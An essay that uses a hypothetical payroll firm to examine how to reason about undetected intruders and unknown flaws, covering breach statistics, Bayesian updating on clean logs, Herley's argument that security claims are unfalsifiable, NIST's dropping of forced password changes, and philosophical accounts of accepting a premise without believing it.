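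The usual source of evidence about intruders is Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours the Google-owned company spent investigating break-ins in 2025. The median dwell time, or how long an attacker had been inside before anyone noticed, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Koreans working in companies' IT departments.

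Victims found the first evidence of the attack themselves in 52 per cent of cases, heard about it from outsiders in 34 per cent, and heard about it from the attackers in the remaining 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, victims first heard from the attackers 44 per cent of the time. The 14-day median should be little comfort to the payroll firm, because a thief copying bank details, unlike a criminal who wants a ransom, never has to reveal the attack.

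Some intruders stay much longer. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives attackers a hidden way back in, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Attackers often put it on equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time anyone notices, the record of how the intruder got in may have been gone for about 300 days.

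Attackers sometimes find flaws before defenders do. Exploiting a software flaw was the most common way in, at 32 per cent of intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days, so attacks began, on average, a week before the fix came out. Installing every fix on the day of its release is therefore not enough. The average doesn't show how many flaws attackers find first, because it excludes flaws that no attacker ever uses.

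These figures also allow a rough estimate of how likely an intruder is to be inside on any given day. Multiply the yearly chance of a break-in by the average length of stay in years. With the invented 5 per cent from the earlier example and a stay of 14 days, the result is

0.05 × 14/365 ≈ 0.002.

With a stay of 393 days, the probability is about 0.054. The estimate for a 14-day stay is probably too low, because it uses a median, which doesn't reflect the few very long stays that would raise an average. Even so, neither estimate makes it likely that an intruder is there now.

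### What clean logs prove

The finance director can still point out that the engineers have looked and found nothing. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on detection power, the probability that a search would find an intruder if there were one.

The engineers' earlier update, from 0.10 to 0.053, was one case of a general formula. Let *b* be the credence in a breach before the search, *d* the detection power, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when nobody is there. The search misses an intruder with probability *b*(1 − *d*) and rightly finds nothing with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), so the credence in a breach after an empty search is

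*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

A worried engineer starts with a credence of *b* = 0.2, well above the rough estimates based on dwell time, and runs a search with a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If the search has a detection power of only 0.1 and finds nothing, the new credence is 0.18 / 0.94, or about 0.19, so the engineer has learned almost nothing. If the detection power is 0.95, the new credence is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 0.013. The table adds a search with intermediate detection power and a less worried colleague who starts at 0.02.

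| Credence before the search | After, *d* = 0.1 | After, *d* = 0.5 | After, *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

A good search that finds nothing lowers even the worried engineer's estimate of the chance of an intrusion below the calm engineer's starting estimate. After a poor search, their estimates still differ by a factor of ten, and more argument about the clean logs won't help. If *d* and *f* are equal, the alarm goes off just as often without an intruder as with one, so an empty search is no evidence either way.

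An outside team repeated the engineers' search. If each search has a detection power of 0.5 and the two miss things independently, both will miss an intruder only a quarter of the time, and the worried engineer's credence falls from 0.2 to about 0.065. But both teams read the same logs. If an intruder had erased the relevant entries, both teams would have missed the intruder for the same reason. In the worst case, the second search adds nothing and the credence stays at 0.12. The director would have got more for the money by asking the outside team to look somewhere else.

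The chance of detecting a breach also depends on the intruder. Suppose the worried engineer's 0.2 is made up of 0.16 for a noisy criminal gang, which the search would catch 95 per cent of the time, and 0.04 for a patient spy, whom it would catch 10 per cent of the time. After an empty search, the probability of a breach falls to about 0.052, but the spy's share of it rises from 20 to 82 per cent. So clean logs should make the engineers worry less about intruders overall, but more of their remaining worry should be about intruders who rarely show up in logs.

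The firm can measure *d* directly. The testers who start from an employee's laptop can try, say, 20 different intrusions without warning the people who watch the logs. If the watchers notice 11, the detection power is about 0.55 for intruders who behave like the testers. Mandiant recommends this kind of exercise and also advises companies to check that their important machines are producing the expected records.

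### Whose base rate?

That leaves *b*, and the published figures are not much help in estimating it. Mandiant's cases are mostly companies that already had an incident to investigate, so they can't show what share of all companies have an intruder. The report also leaves out undiscovered intrusions, which may well last longer than discovered ones. If they do, 14 days is an underestimate, but nobody knows by how much. The engineers would be wrong to choose whatever number suits them.

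Figures for particular industries have a similar problem. Kutscher reports that high-tech companies made up 17 per cent of Mandiant's investigations and financial companies 14.6 per cent. There may be more high-tech companies, or they may be quicker to call Mandiant, so the figures don't show that a high-tech company is more likely to suffer a break-in.

Even a proper survey of all companies might not apply to the payroll firm. It holds bank details for 60,000 people, which makes it a more attractive target than a dental practice, but its barriers and checks make it a harder one. Comparing it only with similar firms would help, but the closer the match, the fewer firms there are to study. If investigators found intruders in five out of a hundred fairly similar firms, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1.6 to 11 per cent. If they found intruders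 in one out of twenty very similar firms, the estimate would still be 5 per cent, but the interval would run from about 0.1 to 25 per cent.

Some of this uncertainty doesn't affect what the engineers should conclude. Suppose they use the hundred firms and assume their log review has a detection power of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Their credence in an intruder after clean logs is then between 0.8 and 6 per cent. Anywhere in that range, they should still follow Clifford and suspend judgment about whether someone is in the network.

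The objection about base rates is much weaker against the belief in unknown flaws, because the firm can use its own record as evidence. Most of the security fixes its engineers installed last year removed a flaw that was in the system before they knew about it. If they installed 40 fixes, and 30 of those flaws were more than a year old, then a year ago the firm's systems had at least 30 flaws that its engineers may not have known about. To believe that there are no unknown flaws today, they would need some reason to think that last year's fixes removed the last of them.

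## Security claims that no observation could refute

No search could show the engineers that their system has no unknown flaws left. If they find another flaw tomorrow, that confirms their belief, and if they find nothing, the remaining flaws may just be harder to find. The finance director may well be suspicious of a belief that nothing could refute. (Critics make the same complaint about some arguments that AI is dangerous.)

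Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, made the complaint precise in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). His main target is security advice, which often takes the form "you must do X to be secure".

### Herley's argument

Herley divides systems into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that won't. He leaves open what counts as a bad outcome, and assumes only that we recognize one when it happens. The argument then has four steps:

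1. If a bad outcome happens, the system was insecure. One theft from the payroll database would settle the matter.
2. If nothing bad has happened, the system may be secure, or its first theft may still be to come. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the theft could always come next year. So nobody can ever observe that a system is secure.
3. To say that X is necessary for security is to say that every secure system has X. Only a secure system without X could refute this.
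4. Nobody can observe that a system without X is secure, so nobody can refute the claim that X is necessary.

No observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure unless it does X, whatever X is. Suppose a consultant tells a payroll firm that it can't be secure until it paints the server room door green. The engineers point to a rival with a brown door and no thefts in thirty years, and the consultant replies that thieves just haven't targeted it yet. Similarly, Herley used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

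A claim that X is *sufficient* is much easier to refute, since one breached system that had X disproves it. Herley thinks people go from calling a measure sufficient to calling it necessary without noticing. A random password of more than 40 characters is enough to defeat guessing, but no evidence can contradict the further claim that nothing shorter is enough.

Changing the definition of "secure" doesn't help much. If the firm defines it as meeting a list of design goals, anyone can check whether the firm meets them, but nobody can show that a goal is unnecessary for preventing thefts. If the firm instead calls a system insecure when a theft *can* happen, then "without X, a theft can happen" means only that X doesn't prevent anything unless the firm adopts it.

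### Why defences pile up

Herley concludes that a new attack, even an imagined one, "can argue a countermeasure in, but no possible observation argues one out". If the firm adopts a useless measure because someone called it necessary, no later evidence will expose the mistake, and the list of measures grows.

The waste is worst when a measure takes time or effort every time people use it. If 400 employees have to change their passwords four times a year, and each change takes ten minutes including the call to the help desk, the firm loses about 267 working hours a year. The firm also cannot easily tell which measures to drop first. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

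Passwords also show how a list of "necessary" measures can become impossible to follow. Suppose that a person with 100 accounts must use a random password for each, never use one twice, and never write any of them down. Let each password have 40 bits of randomness, which means 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) equally likely possibilities, or roughly eight random lowercase letters and digits. The passwords come to 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. The person also has to remember which password belongs to which account, and since there are 100! ways to match them up, that adds log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits. The total is about 4,525 bits, which Herley compares to memorizing the first 1,362 places of π. (Someone who learned the passwords in a fixed order of accounts could get by with 4,000, which is hardly more realistic.)

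Randomness defeats guessing, separate passwords stop a breach at one site from spreading to others, and not writing passwords down keeps anyone from finding them on paper. The three rules don't conflict as long as people treat them as useful options. But if all three are necessary for security, almost nobody with 100 accounts can be secure, and no observation could refute even that. In practice people drop a rule. A password manager writes all the passwords down in encrypted form, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require websites to let people use one.

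### What attackers can and cannot do

Engineers who prove mathematically that a system is secure must start from assumptions about the attacker. Herley distinguishes assumptions about what attackers *cannot* do from assumptions about what they *can* do. A designer might assume that no attacker can carry out a certain calculation in any practical length of time. An attacker who did so would prove the assumption wrong. The designer might also assume that attackers can steal the file in which a website keeps its users' passwords in scrambled form. This assumption would not be refuted even if nobody ever stole the file, because somebody still could.

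The payroll firm's threat model assumes that the criminal group cannot break standard encryption, which a published attack could refute. It also assumes that the group can exploit an undiscovered flaw in any single server, which no number of years without an attack could refute. Designers use the assumed limits on attackers to work out which defences are enough, and the assumed abilities to work out which are needed. So a firm that underestimates its attackers may discover the mistake through a damaging attack, while a firm that overestimates them can keep paying for unnecessary defences indefinitely.

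This contrast is slightly too simple. A firm can learn from a successful attack that its assumptions were wrong only if somebody notices the attack, and the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. A single case can also confirm the assumption that attackers can exploit unknown flaws, even though nothing can refute it, and Mandiant's investigators have seen many such cases.

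Assumptions about what attackers cannot do can also help a firm drop unnecessary security measures. Suppose its engineers accept that nobody can guess a random password of more than 40 characters. Some of those passwords contain no digits, so a password can't need a digit to be secure. Herley mentions this kind of inference but gives it little weight, because it rests on an assumption rather than an observation. The inference is still useful, because an attack could refute the assumption and so far none has.

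NIST reasons similarly about blocklists, lists of common passwords that a website refuses to accept. It advises against very long blocklists because they mainly protect against guessing at the login page, where websites must already limit the number of guesses.

### Adding a deadline or a rate

Herley's argument depends on claims that have no deadline. He notes that a prediction that something will happen can't be refuted "unless an interval is specified". No observation could refute "thieves will get into the payroll database", but adding "by the end of 2030" would make the claim refutable. Similarly, one firm could refute the claim that every firm without internal barriers has a theft at least once every five years.

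He also says that any interesting claim about protecting something must refer to the future, and that this makes the problem unavoidable. I think this goes too far, because a claim about the next five years refers to the future, and in five years the firm will know what happened.

A deadline does have a drawback, because the firm has to choose its defences before the five years are up, and attackers may have changed their methods by then. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot reject the idea that adaptive attackers put security beyond ordinary scientific testing. Biologists still test their claims about pathogens, which also evolve.

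Engineers probably have a rate of theft in mind, since few would claim that every firm without barriers suffers a theft within five years. No single outcome strictly refutes a rate, but a long enough record can make it very hard to believe. If thieves broke into 20 per cent of accounts like Herley's every year, the probability of an account going fifteen years without a break-in would be 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 0.86. His fifteen years without a break-in are therefore decent evidence against the higher rate but almost none against the lower one.

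The payroll firm can't learn much from its own record in this way. If its chance of a break-in were 5 per cent each year, it would still have a 36 per cent chance of going twenty years without one. A hundred independent firms with the same risk would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of all getting through a single year without a break-in, so if they did, that would be strong evidence against the 5 per cent figure, provided that they would have noticed a break-in.

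Testing whether a measure reduces rare attacks takes far more data. Herley imagines an attack that hits one user in a million each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the measure halves this rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need to follow about 47 million users with the measure and 47 million without it for a year. So stating a rate makes a claim testable in principle, but often only a very large company could run the test.

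### Stating the conditions

Herley's own remedy needs less data. He points out that passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than those on ships without them, unless the ship sinks, so anyone who compared all voyages might conclude that lifeboats are useless. The claim to test is that *if a ship sinks*, more people survive when it has lifeboats.

In general, the person recommending a measure should name the conditions under which it makes an observable difference. If those conditions hold and there is no difference, the claim is false. The conditions have to be definite. Herley gives "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of one that is too vague, because whenever an attack fails, someone can say the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

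The payroll firm could claim that if an attacker controls the mail server, the internal barriers will keep that attacker out of the payroll database for at least a week. It can test this without waiting for a real attack by giving its testers control of the mail server on two copies of the network, one with the barriers and one without. If they reach the database within hours on both, the barriers don't work as the engineers said. The test can't show how often real attackers take over mail servers. For that, the firm needs records of incidents elsewhere.

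### How NIST dropped a rule

Forced password changes are an old assume-breach measure. Someone may have captured an employee's password unnoticed, so the firm makes everyone choose a new one every 90 days. This is supposed to lock the thief out. Organizations had been doing this for more than 25 years when Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested it in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). The researchers knew of no earlier measurement of whether it worked.

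Researchers used the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina. Their program started with an old password and made the small changes that people tend to make, such as capitalizing a letter, raising a digit by one or repeating an exclamation mark. It learned from other accounts which changes to try first. Schneier's *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea* quotes an example in which "tarheels#1" becomes "tArheels#1" and then "taRheels#1".

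With no limit on guesses, the program found the new password for 41 per cent of accounts on average, in under three seconds each. For 17 per cent of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on a login page.

This test fits Herley's remedy, though it came six years before his paper. The condition is that a thief has the old password, and the prediction is that a forced change will keep the thief out. The prediction failed for 41 per cent of accounts, and this attack missed the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested how forced changes were supposed to work, but they didn't compare how many break-ins organizations suffered with and without them, so they didn't test whether the measure reduced harm.

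In 2017 NIST advised websites against requiring periodic password changes. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and that the replacements are often similar to the old ones. Its 2025 guidelines prohibit the practice. Websites must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password, so they now act on evidence of compromise instead of assuming it.

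NIST also banned rules that make people mix different types of characters. Herley and van Oorschot trace these rules to a 1978 recommendation that researchers left largely untested for three decades. That recommendation came with advice to store passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what people were choosing. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* reports that stolen password databases eventually showed the rules helped less than people had thought, and that someone who would have chosen "password" was likely to choose "Password1!" instead. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot report that companies with strict rules of this kind appear to fare no better than companies without them.

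Institutions can remove a defence, so Herley's claim that no observation can justify removing one is too strong as a description of what they do. But NIST didn't need to refute the claim that forced password changes are necessary for security, and someone could still insist that every website without them will regret it one day. It was enough that the changes did less than people had expected and had harmful side effects. Paul Grassi, one of the guidelines' main authors, said that the two kinds of rule "did little for security, while absolutely harming user experience" (quoted in Strom, 2017).

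Herley is right that correction is slow when nobody has said what would count as failure. Even after NIST changed its advice, the news spread slowly. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals still thought the agency recommended regular password changes.

### Improvement by counterexample

In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) is more hopeful about how security claims develop. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories improve when scientists refute them, and on Imre Lakatos, who argued that mathematics develops in a similar way. One of Lakatos's examples is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians kept the formula and worked out more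 carefully which solids it applied to.

Böhme wants security researchers to treat their tools in the same way. They should use a tool to protect a program, look for a flaw that the tool missed, and fix it. Then they should find out why the tool missed the flaw, change the tool to catch the most general version of the problem, and start again. After the Spectre attack, for example, the proof about seL4 would need a further requirement that secrets cannot be inferred from running times. Böhme compares security tools to fishing nets, which are useful even though some fish will always slip through, and which people can improve when they see what got away.

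This is a good account of how people improve claims that some set of defences is sufficient, but it doesn't solve Herley's problem, because a successful attack is usually a reason to add a requirement and hardly ever a reason to remove one. Mathematicians can remove an assumption by proving the same theorem without it. The closest equivalent in security is to show that the other defences are enough. The payroll firm could remove one barrier from a test copy of its network and see whether the testers get any further. If they don't, the firm has some reason to drop the barrier, although a more skilful attacker might have got further.

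### Unrefutable, false and unsupported

The finance director would be wrong to reject a claim just because no observation could refute it. Nobody can refute the claim that the firm's software contains an undiscovered flaw, but the record of old flaws makes it very probable. By contrast, the claim that a forced password change locks out anyone who has the old password was easy to test, and it turned out to be false for many accounts. Herley similarly concedes that password advice can be useful without a testable justification, but he says that nobody then gets feedback on whether it works.

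Evidence can also count against a claim without refuting it. If the engineers searched their software with a method that finds most flaws and found none, they should become less confident that a flaw remains, just as clean logs made them less confident that there was an intruder.

Suppose someone claims that the entire staff works for a foreign intelligence service and hides it perfectly. Any search then has zero detection power, so under the formula for clean logs, assuming no false alarms, finding nothing leaves the credence unchanged. Anyone who wants the firm to take the claim seriously needs other evidence, such as how often intelligence services have taken over whole companies.

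## Acting on a premise without believing it

The payroll firm's engineers think there is roughly a 5 per cent chance that an intruder is inside the network, but they design it as though they were certain. If they accept the intruder's presence as a premise without believing it, they still need to know what acceptance involves and when it is reasonable. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman gave the standard accounts of acceptance.

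### Planning on the highest estimate

Cohen defines accepting a proposition as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. Frankish (2004) quotes this definition in *The premising machine* and takes acceptance to involve a commitment to reason from the proposition when the relevant decisions come up.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to take something for granted in one decision and not in another. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, quotes one of his examples. Someone planning a building project must decide whether to do it all at once or in two parts. Each contractor can give only a range of possible costs. The planner takes for granted that every job will cost the top of its range, and uses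 those figures to work out whether there is enough money for the whole project. If someone offered a bet on the actual total, with the closest guess winning, Bratman says, "I would reason differently".

The planner uses the top figure for every job, without believing that every job will cost that much, because, as Lynch explains, someone who underestimates the cost could end up bankrupt with a half-finished building, while overestimating it does much less damage. Bratman also mentions a driver on a narrow, winding road who assumes that a car is coming round each blind turn, even while thinking it unlikely. The engineers are in much the same position.

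Acceptance differs from belief in three ways. It is voluntary, so the engineers can decide to assume there is an intruder, but they can't decide to believe there is one. It is also all-or-nothing, since a premise is either in the plan or not, whereas belief comes in degrees. And people accept things for particular purposes. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass, 2009) describes a coffee shop owner, Jones, who wants to expand into the building next door. When she plans the expansion, she takes it for granted that the building will still be there, but when she thinks about insurance, she allows that it could burn down.

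Premises that someone accepts for different purposes don't have to be consistent with each other. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) quotes Bratman's list of contrasts between acceptance and belief, which includes this one. It matters a good deal to the engineers, who design the barrier around the payroll database on the premise that an attacker has the mail server, and the audit log on the premise that an attacker has the policy administrator. Anyone who *believed* both premises would have to believe that attackers hold both components. The engineers can accept each premise for its own design problem, so they never have to plan for an attacker who controls everything.

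### The intruder nobody reports

An engineer draws a network diagram with an intruder on the mail server. The next day, a client asks whether anyone has stolen its data, and the engineer says that there is no sign of it and that it probably hasn't happened. The engineer is sincere both times, and would bet at even odds that a thorough investigation would find no intruder. Nobody calls the police about the intruder in the diagram, because a report would assert that a break-in had happened.

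Bratman holds that acceptance is more than supposition or pretence, and the firm's practice shows the difference. The engineers are supposing when they discuss what an attacker on the mail server could reach. The testers are pretending when they play the intruder. The engineers accept the premise when they spend money on the barrier and put up with the inconvenience.

Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes what this takes psychologically. Our beliefs normally shape what we notice, infer and do without any effort on our part. To accept something we don't believe, we have to catch the belief before it has its usual effects, block it, and reason from the accepted premise instead. Soter calls this gating and compares it with keeping a straight face at bad news, which psychologists have found to be tiring and to make people worse at other demanding tasks. (Those experiments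 were about emotions, so they support her account of acceptance only by analogy.)

If Soter is right, people who accept a premise without believing it will sometimes fail to act on it, especially when they are busy. An engineer who believes the network is clean might open a temporary connection from the mail server to the payroll database late on a Friday to fix a fault, then forget to close it. A firm can rely less on willpower by building the premise into its equipment, for example with a gateway that checks every request regardless of what the engineers believe.

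### When a precaution pays

Engineers still need to know when an unlikely premise is worth accepting. Suppose that a breach would cost *L*, and that a precaution costs *c* and would remove a fraction *r* of the loss. If the probability of a breach is *p*, the firm's expected loss is *pL* without the precaution and *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with it. The precaution pays when the second figure is smaller, which happens when

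*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose the barrier in front of the payroll database costs $20,000 a year, a theft would cost the firm $5 million, and the barrier would halve that loss. The threshold for building it is then a yearly break-in chance of 20,000 / (0.5 × 5,000,000) = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. At the invented yearly chance of 5 per cent, the barrier saves an average of $125,000 a year. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure that nobody will break in this year should still build it.

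The same engineer should not treat the matter as an emergency. Shutting down payroll, hiring investigators and warning every client might cost $600,000 and prevent 80 per cent of the loss. That would pay only if the probability of an intruder exceeded 0.15, and the engineer's credence is 0.053. Calling the police is much cheaper, but with no trace of a crime to investigate, they could hardly reduce the loss. If the call takes $500 of staff time and would save $50 of the $5 million, it would pay only if the probability exceeded 10, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

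The relevant probability depends on the precaution. For the barrier, which works all year, it is the chance of a break-in at any time in the year. A one-off search helps only if an intruder is present during it. The rough estimates of that probability from dwell times are 0.002 for short stays and 0.054 for very long ones. If a search cost $20,000 and also halved the loss, its threshold would be 0.008. That lies between the two estimates, so the firm couldn't tell from them whether the search was worth the money.

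(The formula also treats a dollar lost as equally bad whether or not it ruins the firm. And if *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, which would let in almost any fear.)

Even with this formula, an engineer has reasons to accept a premise instead of simply acting on the 5 per cent. Klass lists three of Bratman's reasons for acceptance: it simplifies reasoning, some errors are worse than others, and people have to cooperate. The formula accounts only for the unequal errors. Designing a network involves hundreds of small decisions about which connections to allow, and nobody is going to estimate *p*, *r* and *L* for each of them. Once the team has agreed to assume an attacker on the mail server, they can make most of those decisions quickly, and colleagues with different credences can work on the same design. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), a paper on the logic of such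 premises, says that people who accept a proposition stop treating it as something to bet on, but only within some range of circumstances.

The engineers often don't need an exact probability. Lennertz imagines someone in a $3,000 suede coat who puts the chance of rain anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent. Any chance in that range is a good reason to take an umbrella. If the engineers can say only that the yearly chance of a break-in is between 1 and 20 per cent, the $20,000 barrier is worth building at any figure in that range. A measure that cost $200,000 and halved the loss would be worth it only above 8 per cent, which falls within their range, so they would have to settle on a figure to make that decision. Lennertz thinks people can accept a probability as a premise just as they accept other things, though it is usually irrational to pick one outside the range their evidence supports.

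That restriction makes the evidential norm apply again. The engineers may accept a premise they don't believe, but they need a credence to judge whether it's worth accepting, and Hume's rule still applies to that credence. The size of the loss belongs in *L*, so an engineer who raises *p* because a theft would be terrible counts the same harm twice.

### Who should set the threshold?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid thresholds of this kind. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding how bad a mistake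 would be is a value judgement, so on Rudner's view scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

The engineers take such a risk if they write "the network is clean" in a report to the board. By leaving out the 5 per cent, they decide for the board that it is small enough to ignore.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, so they don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold for acceptance could suit them all. On this view the engineers should write "0.053" in the report, and the finance director, the clients and the insurer can each apply their own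 threshold. This is good advice for anyone who writes security reports. But Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who states a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that people have credences without first accepting any claim about them.

Isaac Levi argued in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that deciding what to believe is separate from deciding what to do. Rudner's argument works only if accepting a hypothesis means acting on it. Someone trying to find out the truth also has to weigh the risk of error, but against the drawback of having no answer, and the cost of a lawsuit is irrelevant. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes Levi's rule as one that ties acceptance to "expected epistemic utility", which is roughly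 how much a conclusion would be worth to an inquirer. (Levi's "acceptance" is therefore closer to belief than Cohen's or Bratman's.) The engineers could conclude from last year's records that nobody broke in and still build the barrier, because the standard for believing that differs from the standard for deciding what to build.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgements enter research long before anyone states a conclusion or a probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone has to classify the borderline slides, and counting them as tumours risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks harm to the public.

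The people who review the firm's logs do the same with odd-looking logins. Suppose a strict rule, which flags only blatant cases, would catch an intruder half the time and raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. A looser rule would catch an intruder 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 20 per cent of the time. If the reviewers start with a credence of 0.10 that there is an intruder and find nothing, their credence falls to about 0.053 under the strict rule and 0.014 under the looser one. Which rule they use depends partly on whether they think missing an intruder is worse than spending a weekend on a false alarm.

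Jeffrey's side can fairly reply that the firm should also report the detection power and the false-alarm rate, so that readers can judge the result for themselves. The firm ought to do this. It would leave much of the decision to readers, but no report can leave them all of it. In this case, the engineers estimated the detection power by having testers try 20 intrusions that somebody had to choose.

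In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas added that values may affect how much evidence we ask for but may not replace evidence. So the engineers may demand stronger proof that the network is clean because a theft would hurt 60,000 people. But they may not treat that harm as evidence that a theft has happened, and the director may not treat the price of the barriers as evidence that it hasn't.

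### Stakes and belief

Some philosophers defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something, or may rationally believe it, can depend on how bad a mistake would be, even if the evidence stays the same.

Lynch quotes a famous case by the philosopher Keith DeRose. A couple drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon and see long queues. The husband suggests coming back on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and the bank was open. But they have written a large cheque that will bounce unless they pay in their wages before Monday. His wife points out that banks change their hours and asks whether he *knows* it will be open. "Remaining as confident as I was before", he says no, and goes in to check. Defenders of encroachment say that he would have known if less had been at stake. (DeRose himself explains the case by a change in what the word "know"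 means in the conversation.)

Even if encroachment is true, it helps the engineers less than it first seems to. High stakes might make it irrational for the director to believe that the network is clean, but they wouldn't make it rational for anyone to believe that there is an intruder, since the evidence still supports a credence of only 0.05. The director and the engineers would both have to suspend judgement, as Clifford wanted, and the engineers would still need a premise for their design.

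The threshold formula can also explain the husband's behaviour without his beliefs changing. Suppose he is 95 per cent confident that the bank will be open, that queuing now would take $20 worth of his time, and that a bounced cheque would cost $1,000. Queuing now would prevent the whole loss, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the bank will be closed is above 2 per cent. He thinks it is 5 per cent, so he should queue. If the loss were $100, the threshold would be 20 per cent and he should drive home.

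Lynch argues that the harm an error would cause is a reason for accepting things, not for believing them. An investigator would make no sense if they said that the evidence for a claim is very strong, but that the claim is untrue because acting on it would be disastrous if it were false. Ema Sullivan-Bissett has proposed a subtler role for the stakes, in which they determine how much evidence a person requires and the evidence then determines the belief. Lynch compares this to a lecturer who chooses a pass mark for practical reasons and marks the essays purely on their merits. But if the lecturer marked the essays first and then chose the pass mark, the practical reasons would be among the reasons a student failed, and Lynch thinks the same would hold for belief.

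Lynch admits having no argument against a third possibility, that worry about the consequences of a mistake causes people to believe differently without giving them a reason to. That seems quite likely, but it would be a fact about psychology and wouldn't show that anyone *ought* to believe differently.

Encroachment also has an odd consequence for the firm. If the firm buys insurance against theft, the stakes fall, and the director may now be entitled to believe that the network is clean, though nothing about the network has changed. Defenders of encroachment can reply that belief exists partly to guide action, so what we may believe should depend on what we are about to do. Philosophers haven't settled this, but the engineers don't have to wait, because both sides would let them build the barrier.

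### When the premise leaks

Acceptance and belief are harder to keep separate in practice than in theory. Soter notes that accepting a proposition for a long time may change a person's beliefs, because it changes what they look for and pay attention to. An engineer who assumes for five years that an intruder is present will read more logs than other people and see more odd things in them.

Reading more logs helps, as long as the engineer also counts the searches that find nothing. The danger is that the engineer will gradually come to believe the premise just from acting on it. Suppose an unusual login turns up on half of all days with an intruder and on 5 per cent of days without one. It should raise a credence of 0.05 that there is an intruder to about 0.34, which is a good reason to investigate. If five years of assuming a breach have pushed the engineer's credence up to 0.5, the same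 login will raise it to 0.91. And if the engineer has come to treat the premise as certain, a clean search can't lower that credence, because Bayes's rule leaves a credence of 1 unchanged.

The leak does most harm when the premise is about a particular person. Lynch discusses a case that the philosopher Alfred Mele uses, in which Gordon, who works for the CIA, is suspected of being a double agent. His colleagues have about the same evidence as his parents, but the colleagues would be in danger if they wrongly trusted him. Lynch suggests that they might think him probably innocent and still treat him as guilty to be safe. Perhaps they can do this for a week, but after a year of locking their drawers when he comes in, they may find his late evenings at the office sinister. The payroll firm's rule that a colleague must approve every change avoids this, because it applies to all the administrators.

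To keep the design premise from influencing the credence, engineers can simply write the two down separately and revise the credence after each search. Bratman's bet is a useful check. If an engineer who had always bet against an intruder starts to bet on one, somebody should ask what new evidence there is.

### When the premise travels

A premise can also mislead people who don't believe it. Jones can safely take the building for granted when she plans her coffee shop, but if she also did so when considering insurance, she would buy none. The firm can make the same mistake just as easily if it uses the engineers' premise to set its budget. If it treats a theft as certain this year, any barrier that halves the loss looks worth buying at up to $2.5 million. At a 5 per cent chance, the limit is $125,000. The premise might also distort how the firm divides its spending between risks. If it treats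 a theft as certain and a fire as a 1 per cent chance, it will spend far too little on sprinklers.

Lennertz quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that accepting a falsehood can simplify an inquiry and is safe if the difference between the falsehood and the truth won't significantly change the answer. The firm's engineers can test this before using the premise in a new decision by working out the answer twice, once with the premise and once with their actual credence. For the $20,000 barrier the answer is yes both times, so the premise does no harm. A $400,000 barrier that also halves the loss is well worth buying if a theft is certain but not if its probability is 5 per cent, so for that decision they should drop the premise and use the probability.

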